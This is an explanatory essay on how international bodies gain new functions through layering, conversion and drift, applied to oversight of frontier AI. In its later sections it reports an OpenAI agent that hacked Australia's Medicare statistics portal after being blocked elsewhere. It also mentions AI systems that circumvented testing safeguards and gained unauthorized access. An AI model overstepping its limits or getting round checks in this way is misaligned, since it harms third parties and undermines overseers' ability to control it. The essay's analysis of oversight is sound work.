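# Layering, conversion and drift: how international bodies gain new functions, and whether these routes could produce oversight of frontier AI

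## Four kinds of gradual institutional change

Gradual institutional change occurs when an organization's rules, or the effects of those rules, change step by step while the organization itself continues. A parliament, a pension scheme or a treaty organization can in this way come to do things that its founders never planned. Political scientists distinguish four kinds: displacement, layering, drift and conversion. They developed these concepts mainly by studying national politics, but the concepts also bear on whether an existing intergovernmental body could come to oversee the most capable AI models.

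In this literature, an institution is a set of rules rather than a building or a staff. The political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen write in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010) that nearly all definitions describe institutions as fairly durable rules, norms and procedures that structure behaviour and that nobody can change easily or instantly. An international body is any standing arrangement through which states act together, whether a treaty organization such as the United Nations or an informal forum such as the G20, and it rests on rules of this sort. Its mandate is what its members have authorized it to do. The mandate may be in a founding treaty (a binding agreement that creates the body and must be ratified by its members), in later resolutions, or in terms of reference that governments agreed.

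### What a change of mandate requires of states

The most demanding way to change a mandate is to amend the founding treaty. Under Chapter XVIII of the United Nations Charter, two thirds of member states must adopt an amendment in the General Assembly. Two thirds, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must then ratify it through their own constitutional procedures, which in many countries means a vote in parliament. Any one of the five can therefore block an amendment by not ratifying it. Once ratified, an amendment binds every member, including those that opposed it.

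Amendment takes time even when it succeeds. The General Assembly adopted Charter amendments on 17 December 1963, and they entered into force on 31 August 1965, according to the treaty record *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*. Among other changes, they enlarged the Economic and Social Council from 18 members to 27, as the United Nations explains in *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*. A further amendment, in force from 1973, doubled that number to 54. All the amendments to the Charter have concerned seats, voting thresholds and the procedure for calling a review conference, so any new functions the United Nations has acquired since 1945 came by other means.

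One of those means is a resolution, which the members' representatives adopt by vote under the body's existing rules, without needing any parliament's approval. The Assembly passed the amendments of 1963 in the form of resolutions. The vote completed the resolutions that day, but the amendments in them had no legal force until the ratifications arrived. A resolution must also stay within the powers that the treaty grants. The General Assembly can set up a new committee or programme by resolution, but it cannot use one to take away a permanent member's veto.

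An informal decision requires even less. Ministers or officials agree on a communiqué, a work plan or new terms of reference, usually by consensus and often without a formal vote. They can do this in an afternoon, but the commitment is weaker, because a government that later changes its mind can ignore the agreement without breaking any law.

### Why early theories stressed stability

Historical institutionalists are political scientists who explain present politics by the rules that past conflicts left behind. For a long time they were better at explaining why institutions last than why they change. Part of the reason, as Mahoney and Thelen point out, is that persistence is almost built into the definition of an institution, so scholars of every theoretical school looked for its causes.

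The explanation they relied on most was path dependence. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, used the term for processes in which each step in one direction makes another more likely, because switching to an alternative gets harder over time. He illustrated this with an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it along with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The chance of drawing red always equals the share of red balls in the urn. The first draw moves that share from one half to either two thirds or one third. Once the urn holds a hundred balls, seventy of them red, another red ball raises the share only from 70 to about 70.3 per cent.

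The share settles, but nobody can predict where, and a hundred trials would probably end in a hundred different mixtures. Early accidents do not cancel out, and the outcome is not guaranteed to be the best one available. In politics, the extra balls correspond to everything that develops around a rule once it exists, such as staff, budgets, habits and groups that benefit from it.

To explain how such hard-to-leave paths begin, historical institutionalists pointed to critical junctures. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), define these as relatively short periods in which the usual economic, cultural, ideological and organizational influences on political action loosen. Powerful actors then have more options than normal, and their choices have larger consequences. Together the two ideas describe long stability broken by brief upheaval, a pattern many scholars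 call "punctuated equilibrium", a term borrowed from evolutionary biology. On this view, anyone who wants an international body to take on a new function can do little except wait for a crisis.

### The turn to slow change

Thelen came to doubt this picture through her work on Germany. She reasoned that if great shocks remake institutions anywhere, they should have done so in a country that went through defeat in two world wars, several changes of regime and foreign occupation within one century. Yet Thelen (2009), in *Institutional Change in Advanced Political Economies*, recounts that the core elements of German vocational training remained recognizable throughout, even though the system changed a great deal. An authoritarian government laid its foundation with a law of 1897, which supported independent artisans to counter a revolutionary labour movement and gave unions no role. By the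 late twentieth century, the system was central to partnership between employers and unions. The most important revisions had come in small steps between the ruptures. One case cannot establish how common this pattern is, but it is awkward for the older theory, which should have worked best in Germany.

Wolfgang Streeck and Thelen (2005) had already separated two questions that earlier work tended to combine: whether a change happens abruptly or in increments, and whether it ends in continuity or in something different. Scholars had studied abrupt breakdown and the small adaptations that keep a system going, but they had few tools for studying small steps that end in transformation. As a result, Streeck and Thelen argued in their *Introduction* to a volume on rich democracies, scholars tended to understate change or treat all of it as minor adjustment.

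Some of these concepts came from studies of the United States. The term "layering" comes from Schickler's *Disjointed Pluralism* (2001), a history of how Congress developed, which found that new arrangements were repeatedly added on top of older structures that served competing interests. Thelen introduced "conversion" in 2003 for cases in which people redirect an existing institution to new purposes. Hacker's *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004) gives the fullest early account of "drift". It argues that American social programmes had come to cover a declining share of the risks people faced, because earnings and families had become less steady while the programmes' rules stayed much the same. Scholars had previously concluded that the American welfare state was stable, because most programmes had survived conservative attempts to cut them.

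Hacker attributes much of this to politics rather than accident. Opponents of the programmes only had to block updates, not repeal anything. The defeat of health care reform in the early 1990s greatly affected who bore the cost of illness, but a researcher who counts enacted laws would miss it.

### The four definitions

Mahoney and Thelen put the four kinds into one scheme. In displacement, new rules replace existing ones. This can happen suddenly, as in a revolution, or slowly, when a new institution competes with an old one and people gradually defect to it. People defected in this way when markets grew up beside the state-controlled economies of China and Cuba.

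Layering means adding new rules on top of or alongside existing ones, which stay in place. In several European countries, Social Democrats stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions but could not prevent the addition of voluntary private pensions alongside them. Conservatives hope that the private share will grow over the years.

Drift occurs when a change in circumstances alters the effect of existing rules. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, give the example of the American minimum wage, which is not indexed to inflation and so loses value as prices rise unless Congress raises it.

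Conversion also leaves the text unchanged, but people put the rules to a new use. The same three authors cite the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, which Congress meant to break up business trusts that acted "in restraint of trade". Corporations then persuaded federal courts that union organizing was also in restraint of trade.

Mahoney and Thelen tell the kinds apart by four tests:

| Kind of change | Do the old rules disappear? | Do people neglect to update them? | Does their effect or application change? | Do new rules appear? |
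|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Layering | No | No | No | Yes |
| Drift | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conversion | No | No | Yes | No |

The dashes mark tests that don't clearly apply, since rules that have disappeared can't be neglected or reinterpreted. The third "No" for layering is an oversimplification. Mahoney and Thelen write that added rules change how the original ones structure behaviour, and they expect that adding a voucher option to a school system will unsettle neighbourhood schools over time. The entry makes most sense as a description of the moment of change, when the old rule still applies exactly as before.

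Drift and conversion differ only in the test of neglect, and in practice they can be hard to tell apart. The sign of conversion is that somebody began to use the rule differently. Definitions of drift also differ over intention. Hacker allowed in 2004 that drift may be wholly inadvertent, whereas the 2015 definition refers to rules that actors deliberately hold in place. Hacker's wider sense is more useful for international bodies, because a treaty can go without an update for decades when its members disagree about what the update should contain, even if no one planned that result.

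### How small reforms add up: the House of Lords

Mahoney and Thelen's opening example is the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament. By the early nineteenth century its membership was hereditary. The Labour Party, founded in 1900, was committed to abolishing it but never did, despite several opportunities. A Liberal government curbed the chamber's powers in 1911, a Conservative government added life peers (members whose heirs do not inherit the seat) in 1958, and a Labour government later removed most of the hereditary peers. By 2006 the chamber, once an assembly of aristocrats, had unexpectedly become a significant defender of civil liberties.

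Mahoney and Thelen date the last of these reforms to 2000, but the statute is from 1999. The reform was incomplete because up to 92 hereditary peers kept their seats, as a House of Lords Library briefing of July 2026 explains. By-elections filled the places of those who left. Parliament ended this exception with the *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026*, and the last hereditary members lost their right to sit on 29 April 2026. Eighty-five remained when the bill completed its final stages in March. The government gave life peerages to 29 of them after the opposition argued that it relied on their experience.

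By the four tests, the life peerages of 1958 were a case of layering, and the laws of 1999 and 2026 displaced the hereditary rule in two stages. Hacker expected that successful layering, drift or conversion would make it easier to alter or eliminate the older arrangement afterwards. The Lords fits that expectation, because life peers made up most of the chamber by the end, and the government had life peerages to offer the hereditary peers it was removing. But each step was an ordinary Act of Parliament, which a government with a majority can usually obtain, and international bodies have no such legislature. The example is therefore a poor guide to how readily states would agree to each reform, though it is a good guide to how reforms accumulate.

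### One international body, changed in four ways

The same caution applies to the whole typology, since it comes from studies of domestic institutions, including Congress, welfare states and German vocational training. Fioretos (2011), in *Historical Institutionalism in International Relations*, urged scholars of world politics to make more use of this tradition. An invented case can at least show what the four kinds of change would look like in world politics.

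Suppose sixty states have ratified a treaty on dam safety that creates a small body with a secretariat. Each member may submit a yearly report on its large dams, and the secretariat may ask members to clarify their reports. The treaty defines a "large dam" as any government-owned dam more than 100 metres high.

Displacement would mean that the members replace the article on voluntary reports with a duty to report and to admit inspectors. They would have to amend the treaty and wait for ratifications. Displacement could also happen more slowly, if a dozen states set up a rival body with compulsory reporting and the others gradually switch to it, until the old body receives no reports.

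With layering, the members leave the treaty's article on reports unchanged and adopt a resolution that creates a review programme, in which a team of foreign engineers visits any state that volunteers. Three states sign up in the first year. If development banks later start to ask for a review before they lend money for a dam, most states that want to build one will find the review hard to refuse, and the yearly report will become a formality.

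Conversion could begin in the secretariat. Its staff have the power to ask members for clarification, and for years they have used it to correct misprints. A new director uses it to ask for structural calculations and maintenance logs, and publishes a list of the questions that members have left unanswered. If the members accept this, a clerical power has become, without a vote, something close to an audit. But they may well object, and they can cut the budget or choose another director.

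Drift can happen without anyone inside the body initiating it. Private companies come to own most new dams, which fall outside the definition. The reports still cover every government-owned dam above 100 metres, but those dams make up a smaller share of the world's total each year. Some members propose a wider definition, but others, whose companies would bear the cost, block it. Drift can also expand a body's coverage. If governments bought up private dams, the same definition would cover more dams each year.

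The kind of change does not depend on its legal form. If the members set up the review programme by a new treaty among themselves, it would still be layering, and an informal forum that runs on agreed terms of reference could go through displacement in one meeting. The typology also does not measure how much a change achieves. The review programme is layering on its first day, with three volunteers, and still layering twenty years later, when a state can hardly finance a dam without it. Announcing on the first day that the body "now oversees" dam safety would correctly identify a change but greatly overstate its effect.

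Similar announcements are likely for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Oversight of these models would require a body that can obtain information about them, check it independently and attach consequences to what it finds. If states used displacement to write these powers into an existing treaty, they would need much the same ratifications as for a new one. Layering, conversion and drift can happen without those ratifications, so one of them might give an existing international body real oversight of frontier AI. How far each can go depends on how much room the body's rules leave and which members can block a change.

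## What would count as real oversight of frontier AI

Much of the international work on AI does not supply the information, independent checks and consequences that oversight requires. Governments hold summits, commission scientific reports and agree on principles, and a body can support all of these for years without learning anything the companies have not already published. One way to judge a claim that an existing body has taken on oversight is to rank the functions a body might perform by how much they require of companies and states.

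### A ladder of functions

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, made an early list of eight functions that international institutions might perform for AI. Four concern research and access to technology. The other four are setting safety standards, helping others apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power. At the time, they found existing efforts to build consensus and set standards, but little oversight or certification. They left open whether new or existing bodies should perform these functions.

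"Monitoring compliance" can mean anything from reading a company's own account of its safety tests to searching its records. A scale for judging oversight has to divide monitoring into finer levels. It can leave out research and the distribution of technology, because neither constrains developers.

| Function | What the body needs | Can a resolution or voluntary agreement supply it? |
|---|---|---|
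| Convening | A venue, a small staff, governments willing to attend | Yes |
| Shared scientific assessment | Experts, a secretariat, published evidence | Yes |
| Standards | Technical expertise and agreement among members | Yes, if the standards are voluntary |
| Self-reporting | Willing developers, a common format, staff to read the reports | Yes, while developers cooperate |
| Incident notification | A definition of an incident, a deadline, a contact point with staff always on duty | Partly: it can create the channel, but only law can penalize silence |
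| Independent testing | Access to models, specialist evaluators, computing power, rules on confidentiality | Partly: a developer can grant access and later withdraw it |
| Inspection | A right to enter premises and read records, inspectors whom states trust | Rarely, unless a state gives standing consent |
| Consequences for refusal | Control over something the refusing party wants | Publicity, yes; anything heavier depends on states |

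Convening, assessment and standards are the easiest functions for an international body to add. Members can vote to hold a yearly meeting or appoint a scientific panel, and pay for it from the body's ordinary budget. The panel needs no company's consent, because it works from published research. These functions prepare for oversight but do not provide it. For example, if governments have already agreed how much hacking ability is too much, they will find it easier to act when evaluators discover that a model can break into well-defended computer networks.

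Self-reporting and incident notification provide information that outsiders lack. Companies send self-reports on a schedule and notifications when something goes wrong. International bodies have states as members, but companies hold the information. A UN General Assembly resolution can request both kinds of report, but it cannot require companies to send them, and as a rule it does not bind states either. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. A duty to report must therefore come from national law in a country where the company operates, or from the company's own promise.

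Even then, the body knows only what the company has noticed and passed on. Independent testing reduces that dependence, because outside evaluators decide what to try on the model, though the developer still provides it. Testing is expensive because it requires computing power and people with skills for which AI companies pay very well. Evaluators also need access to versions of the model that ordinary users never see. A company can provide the computing power and access by contract, without any treaty or law, but it can also decline to renew the contract or hand over the next model too late. Ho and colleagues expected that even an international research project on AI safety could struggle to get adequate access to models.

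With inspection, the outsiders also choose what to look at. Evaluators can establish how the model they received behaves, while inspectors could find out whether the company runs that same model in its data centres and whether it has others that it did not mention. States and companies resist such access because it exposes commercial and sometimes military secrets. A resolution can create a team of inspectors, but the right of entry has to come from a treaty, national law or a standing agreement with the state concerned. Some bodies in other fields have gained such powers, so an AI inspectorate could in principle gain them too.

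All of these arrangements are fragile if developers can refuse without consequence. The lightest consequence is publicity, since a body allowed to publish its findings can name a company that turned evaluators away. States control the heavier ones, such as the loss of a licence, a market or a supply of chips. They may not need a treaty to act together. Governments could agree informally to stop buying models from any developer that refuses testing, and each could do so under its own procurement rules. Whether the threat worked would depend on how much those governments spend on models.

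A body need not take on these functions in order. It could arrange tests with one company before any standards exist, though it would then struggle to explain what the results mean. The functions can also be split among several bodies. The Atlantic Council, in *Want AI you can trust?*, argues for a network of national and regional institutes that share methods and data without a central authority. Such a network could do much of the testing, but many governments have no institute capable of testing a frontier model. An international body could give those governments access to the results and a reason to believe them.

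### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Some governments have already asked for functions from the upper rungs of the ladder. On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint appeal that President Alexander Stubb drew up with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. The signatories point out that capable AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems. They make three requests, each to a different audience.

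They ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments and regional organizations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Their request to UN member states is to start from the international mechanisms that already exist and to "explore creating" a new institution. Its tasks would be to set standards, "enable verification" and call governments together when a model passes certain capability thresholds.

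In the last request, the signatories say that states should build on existing mechanisms but only explore a new institution. They do not name the mechanisms or specify what these should become able to do, so a supporter of almost any existing body can cite the Call in its favour. "Enable verification" is also a modest request. Verification means that someone other than the party concerned checks whether a statement is true or a commitment has been kept. An institution could enable it by publishing test methods or accrediting laboratories, without checking anything itself. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), a news report, describes a body that would "verify compliance", which is much more than the signatories requested.

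Of the rungs on the ladder, the Call covers convening, standards, incident notification and independent testing. It does not explicitly mention inspection or consequences for refusal. The word "mandatory" has no legal force here, because the request is addressed to companies, and a company that tests its models voluntarily can stop. Testing becomes mandatory when a government with authority over the company requires it by law.

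This is why the list of signatories matters. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), a press release from the Finnish president, reports 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. Finland's president and prime minister signed, as did the president of the European Commission. The other signatories were leaders or ministers of Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

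Neither the United States nor China was among them. Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later and also listed the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as absent. The statement stayed open for endorsements, and about 30 countries had signed by 2 November, according to the Slovak news agency report *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (Teraz.sk, 2026).

The appeal's growth from 20 to about 30 signatories shows support on several continents but adds little legal authority over the main developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so the United States has the most direct power to make them admit evaluators. The signatories can offer or withhold access to their own markets, which are large when the European Union is included. A government's absence from the list is only weak evidence that it opposes international oversight. For example, the British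 prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20.

### What a body would have known about the Medicare breach

An incident from the same summer can help test what each function would be worth. Services Australia is the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, broke into the agency's online portal for Medicare statistics. The most detailed account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

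OpenAI was using the agent internally to research medical spending, without the typical safeguards of its public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to reach non-public data at another government institute. It then hacked the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

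It therefore took 92 days for the news to reach the head of government's office. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, at least 29 more before it wrote to anyone in Australia, and another nine while the news was inside the Australian government. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. Albanese had also signed the Call, which includes a request for shared incident reports and appeared two days after his office heard about the breach.

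Suppose an international body for frontier AI had existed that summer. If it only convened governments, it would have learned of the breach when Albanese told the Unitednations, more than three months after it happened. A scientific panel would have learned no sooner, although it might have warned in general terms that agents can attack real systems when something blocks their task. A body that set standards might have told developers to keep agents without safeguards off the open internet, or to review their activity within days, but it would not have known whether OpenAI complied.

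Regular self-reports would have helped little. A quarterly report covering April to June would have been due in July, probably before OpenAI's review found the incident, so even an honest report could have left it out. The next one would have arrived in October, when the breach was already public.

A duty to report incidents would have done better. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August and had 72 hours to report it, the body would have known by 15 August, almost four weeks before the email to Services Australia. But the 72 hours would start only when the company noticed the breach, so the rule would not have shortened the first 54 days. The rule would also need a definition of a serious incident that covered this case. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information, and a company could argue on those grounds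 that an incident was not serious. The body would also have needed staff on duty to read the notification and a current list of whom to call in each country, or it would have added to the delay.

The independent testing that governments usually propose takes place before deployment, as in the Call, so it may not have covered this agent, which OpenAI was using internally and had not released. Evaluators with access to internal models might have seen such an agent attack a simulated website that refused it data, perhaps before June. That would have been valuable evidence of a dangerous tendency, but they would still not have known about the breach in Australia.

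Inspectors with a right to read OpenAI's logs would have faced the same billions of runs as OpenAI's own staff. They could in principle have found the breach on the day it happened, but there is no reason to think they would have been quicker than the staff. More realistically, they could have asked months earlier whether anyone was monitoring these agents while they ran. Afterwards, they could have checked OpenAI's statement about patient records. Services Australia could examine its own servers, but for records of the agent's activity it depended on the "supporting evidence" OpenAI offered to provide.

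Consequences for refusal or delay would not have revealed anything by themselves, but they might have shortened the four weeks when OpenAI had recorded the breach and Australia did not know about it. As it was, Albanese publicly rebuked the company for taking far too long to disclose it (Kobie 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The breach also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. Such a law could give Australia some of the oversight that an international body would give all countries, if Australia can enforce it against a company based abroad.

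One incident cannot establish which function matters most. In the Medicare case, the company searched its records, found the breach and disclosed it, though late. If a company does not search, or decides to keep quiet, a duty to notify produces no report, and testing and inspection become more important than this case suggests.

### Telling a gain in function from a change on paper

In *From metaphors to measures*, Rocco and Thurston (2013) observed that research on drift, conversion and layering had not produced clear empirical indicators to tell these processes apart. They argued that scholars should pay more attention to measurement, set out observable indicators for several mechanisms of change, and checked them against existing studies in political economy.

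Such indicators help establish which kind of change is under way. Assessing oversight of frontier AI also requires knowing whether the change has given a body a new ability. Here too, the evidence should be things an outsider could observe, with little weight given to what the body or its members call the change. The ladder suggests four checks.

1. Does the body receive information about frontier models that it did not have before and that developers have not published?
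2. Can its evaluators or inspectors examine a model without asking the developer or the state for consent each time?
3. Does it have a budget and staff that will last beyond the current enthusiasm?
4. Have its findings changed what a developer or a government does?

The questions about information, access and conduct correspond to the three parts of oversight, so a body can reasonably be said to oversee frontier AI only if the answer to all three is "yes". The question about budget and staff is about whether it can keep doing so. A body with one "yes" may still have made real progress. For instance, if it starts to receive confidential incident reports, it has gained a function and can accurately be described as a body that collects them.

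Each check can mislead. A company may send a long report that repeats what is already on its website, so the reader has to compare the two. An access agreement may look permanent but cover only models that the developer nominates, so the developer still consents case by case. A secretariat may have thirty employees, all on loan from one government that can recall them. Conduct is the hardest to check, because companies have many reasons to delay a release or repair a fault. The evidence is most convincing when the change is specific to the finding and follows soon after it, or when the company acted against its commercial interest.

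The checks also help detect conversion and drift, which an observer who reads only new resolutions will miss. If the staff of an existing body began obtaining unpublished test results under an old right to request information, the first check would reveal the shift even though no text had changed.

Most recent activity on AI has instead produced a great deal of text. The Atlantic Council complains that guidance is outpacing implementation, and that organizations report AI incidents inconsistently, if at all. It suggests tracking whether countries have the capacity to carry out their AI strategies and regulations, not only whether they have adopted them. The same reasoning applies to the Call, which has so far changed nothing by the four checks. That is no criticism of an appeal that asks others to act, but it means the Call is not evidence that oversight exists.

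A later step, in Paris, comes closer to real oversight. On 9 November 2026, governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the participating governments acknowledge that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed a Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The French group CeSIA objected that the document had no means of enforcement.

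That objection applies mainly to the check about conduct, since a company faces no penalty for breaking a voluntary promise. A pledge to test also gives outsiders no access unless the developer hands over the model. The promise to share warnings is more likely to help, because it could produce new information without any change in the law. Less than a month has passed, so it is too early to expect results. A fair test will be whether the developer tells the affected government about the next breach comparable to the Medicare case within days, rather than after twelve weeks.

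## Judging which route a body's rules and members allow

Whether a body can change by layering, conversion, drift or displacement depends partly on its rules and partly on its members. Political scientists have proposed two schemes for judging which kind to expect. Mahoney and Thelen developed one, mostly from national cases, as part of their general theory. Hanrieder (2014), in *Gradual change in international organisations*, designed the other for bodies in which the states with most of the votes often don't have most of the resources.

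### Veto possibilities and discretion

Mahoney and Thelen ask how strong the veto possibilities are, that is, the means defenders of the present arrangement have to block a change. Defenders are strong if one of them is very powerful, or if a proposal has to pass many stages and they can block it at any of them. They may use means inside the institution, such as votes, or outside it. Their strength also varies by subject. An independent central bank may be able to block a change to financial rules but not a change to welfare benefits.

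They also ask how much discretion the rules leave to those who interpret and apply them. If a law grants unemployment benefit to people who are "actively seeking work", officials must decide what counts as seeking. Over time, such decisions can change what a law does. When Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1964, a political compromise left it weak, more or less by design. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, judges interpreted the law broadly, and the United States ended up with one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

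Strong vetoes and low discretion favour layering. Defenders can block the removal of old rules, and the wording is too precise to reinterpret, so reformers add new rules alongside them. Mahoney and Thelen argue that defenders who can protect existing rules cannot necessarily prevent additions, though they say little about why. Two likely reasons are that an addition takes nothing away from anyone at first and that it may go through a different procedure. The argument is much weaker where an addition needs the same vote as a repeal.

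If vetoes are strong but discretion is high, they expect drift. Open reinterpretation is difficult because defenders of the existing rules can resist it. But a veto can only block action, and as the world changes, someone has to act for an old rule to keep its effect. Lax enforcement can weaken the rule's effect further. In the United States, workplace safety results have varied greatly between presidents under the same laws, depending on how vigorously the responsible agency enforced them.

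Weak vetoes and low discretion lead to displacement. Challengers replace the rule because it is too precise to reinterpret and nobody can block its replacement.

Where vetoes are weak and discretion is high, challengers can put existing rules to a new use instead of replacing them, which is called conversion. Mahoney and Thelen illustrate the role of ambiguity with the line of the American Constitution that lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. New readings of it supported labour rights in the 1930s and civil rights in the 1960s. However, the example meets only the condition of high discretion, not that of weak vetoes, because the Constitution is extremely hard to amend.

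Hacker had proposed a similar matrix in 2004, and it handles that example better. Béland and Powell (2016), in *Continuity and change in social policy*, reproduce it alongside the later one and note that the labels and definitions differ somewhat. The expected results differ in every cell:

| Barriers to formal change | Discretion | Mahoney and Thelen | Hacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Low | Layering | Drift |
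| Strong | High | Drift | Conversion |
| Weak | Low | Displacement | Layering |
| Weak | High | Conversion | Revision (formal reform) |

The two matrices disagree mainly because they count vetoes differently. Hacker counts only the power to block changes to a rule's text as a veto, and treats defenders' ability to resist reinterpretation as part of discretion, his other dimension. Mahoney and Thelen count both as veto powers. The American minimum wage is a fixed sum, so it leaves almost no discretion, and opponents of an increase can often block it. Hacker's matrix correctly predicts drift in this case, whereas Mahoney and Thelen's predicts layering. In their 2015 chapter, Hacker and colleagues leave discretion out of the conditions for drift, which are how sensitive a rule's effects are to its surroundings, whether its design encourages updating, and how easily opponents can block an update.

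Anyone assessing an international body should therefore avoid a single rating of "strong" or "weak". A member may be able to block an amendment to the founding treaty but not a new programme, or to block both but not stop the secretariat from using an old power differently.

### Who brings the change about

Mahoney and Thelen connect each cell with a type of change agent, defined by whether the actor wants to preserve the institution and whether the actor follows its rules.

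Insurrectionaries want to get rid of an institution and mobilize openly against its rules, aiming for rapid displacement. Subversives also want the institution gone, but they obey its rules and hide how much they want to change, so they tend to work through layering. In Brazil under authoritarian rule, advocates of local health care joined the existing system and built up municipal services within and alongside it. After the transition to democracy, these services became the basis of a universal, decentralized system.

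Parasitic symbionts want an institution to survive because they live off it, but they act against its purpose and so cause drift. In Kenya, for example, con men sold forged land documents to people who trusted such papers. Politicians neglected the problem and adopted similar methods, and land titles gradually lost their value as proof of ownership. Mutualistic symbionts break the letter of a rule to serve its spirit, and they usually make the institution more robust.

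Opportunists have no settled view of the institution and use whatever it offers. When they change it, they usually do so by conversion. French employers, for example, converted laws that a Socialist government passed in 1981 to strengthen trade unions. They exploited ambiguities in the text to set up their own forms of worker representation, which competed with the unions and weakened them further.

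These are roles, and one actor can play different roles in different institutions. They matter mostly for forming coalitions. Opportunists in effect support the existing order while change looks unlikely, but they may join the insurrectionaries once it looks inevitable, as many citizens did when communism fell in Eastern Europe. A reform in an international body could gain its last few votes in the same way. The typology is hard to use for prediction because a successful subversive looks like a loyal supporter until late in the process.

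### Votes and resources in international bodies

Much research on international organizations treats the member states as a principal and the organization as their agent. On this view, an organization changes when its members agree on new instructions or when its staff escape the members' control. Hanrieder objects that members often disagree, and that a powerful state which cannot win a vote has other ways to influence what the organization does. She therefore distinguishes between formal power, which comes from votes, seats and procedural rights, and material power, which comes from resources the body needs. The relevant resource depends on the body's work, and is mostly money for UNICEF, armed forces for NATO and market size for the World Trade Organization. For a body overseeing frontier AI, it would be control over the companies and chips, and a state could pay most of the budget without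 having any such control.

Her scheme starts from a coalition of states that wants reform and asks which kinds of power it holds:

| | Has material power | Lacks material power |
|---|---|---|
| **Has formal power** | Deliberate reform | Drift |
| **Lacks formal power** | Layering | Change led by staff |

A coalition with both the votes and the money can decide on a reform and pay for it. During the 1990s, the main donors to the World Bank, where votes are weighted, called for environmental principles in its lending and withheld contributions to press for them. The Bank changed its practice considerably.

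If a coalition has the votes but not the resources, it can pass its decision, but powerful states may then reduce their support or work through another organization, as some did in response to decisions at UNESCO. If they do, the body loses influence in its field. If a coalition has the resources but not the votes, opponents can keep it from changing the core of the organization, so it pays for new units or programmes beside that core. The World Bank, for example, came to run more than a thousand trust funds that are financed by individual donors and only loosely tied to its central structures.

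Where no coalition is pushing for reform, Hanrieder expects staff to matter most. They may adapt routines within their mandate, or gradually take on tasks nobody gave them. She does not claim that staff are passive elsewhere, since officials often work with like-minded states.

The scheme suits international bodies because their rules tend to separate voting power from material power. In the many United Nations organizations that give each state one vote, small states can outvote the large ones that provide most of the resources. Even the weighted votes of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund give weaker states more say than their actual power would. The gap can widen as a body ages, because voting rules stay in place while wealth and military strength shift. A scheme that records only whether vetoes are "strong" does not distinguish a defender who can win a vote from one who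 can withhold money.

Hanrieder's four results do not include conversion. She explains in a note that different actors always use rules in different ways, so she treats reinterpretation as a constant feature of institutions rather than an outcome to explain. (She counts displacement as deliberate reform.) This keeps her scheme simple but makes it less useful to anyone interested in oversight. Staff everywhere reinterpret rules in small ways, but only a few bodies have turned a minor power into an important one. The question about discretion can help identify those bodies, which her scheme cannot do.

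Hanrieder presents "organizational drift" as an analogy to ordinary drift. Unlike in ordinary drift, the coalition has passed a new decision, and the body declines because powerful states object to it. Updating a rule can fix ordinary drift, but it will not bring back a state that left in protest.

### Sixty members and two coalitions

The invented dam safety body, with its voluntary yearly reports, can serve as a numerical example of how the schemes work. Suppose it has 60 members and a budget of $50 million a year. Decisions need a two-thirds majority of all members, so 40 votes pass a proposal and 21 block it.

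A coalition of 45 states, which together pay 15 per cent of the budget ($7.5 million), proposes that the secretariat hire engineers to review every report. This would cost $10 million a year. The other 15 members vote against the proposal, but it passes because they are six votes short of blocking it.

Eight of those 15 opponents pay $40 million of the $50 million budget. They respond by withholding half of their contributions, which cuts the budget to $30 million. If the reviews go ahead, only $20 million is left for everything else. To fill the gap, the 45 states would have to raise their own payments from $7.5 million to $27.5 million. If they cannot, the secretariat will probably postpone the reviews, and the eight may take their dam projects to a development bank where they have more votes. The resolution is still in force, but the body matters less than before, as Hanrieder would expect.

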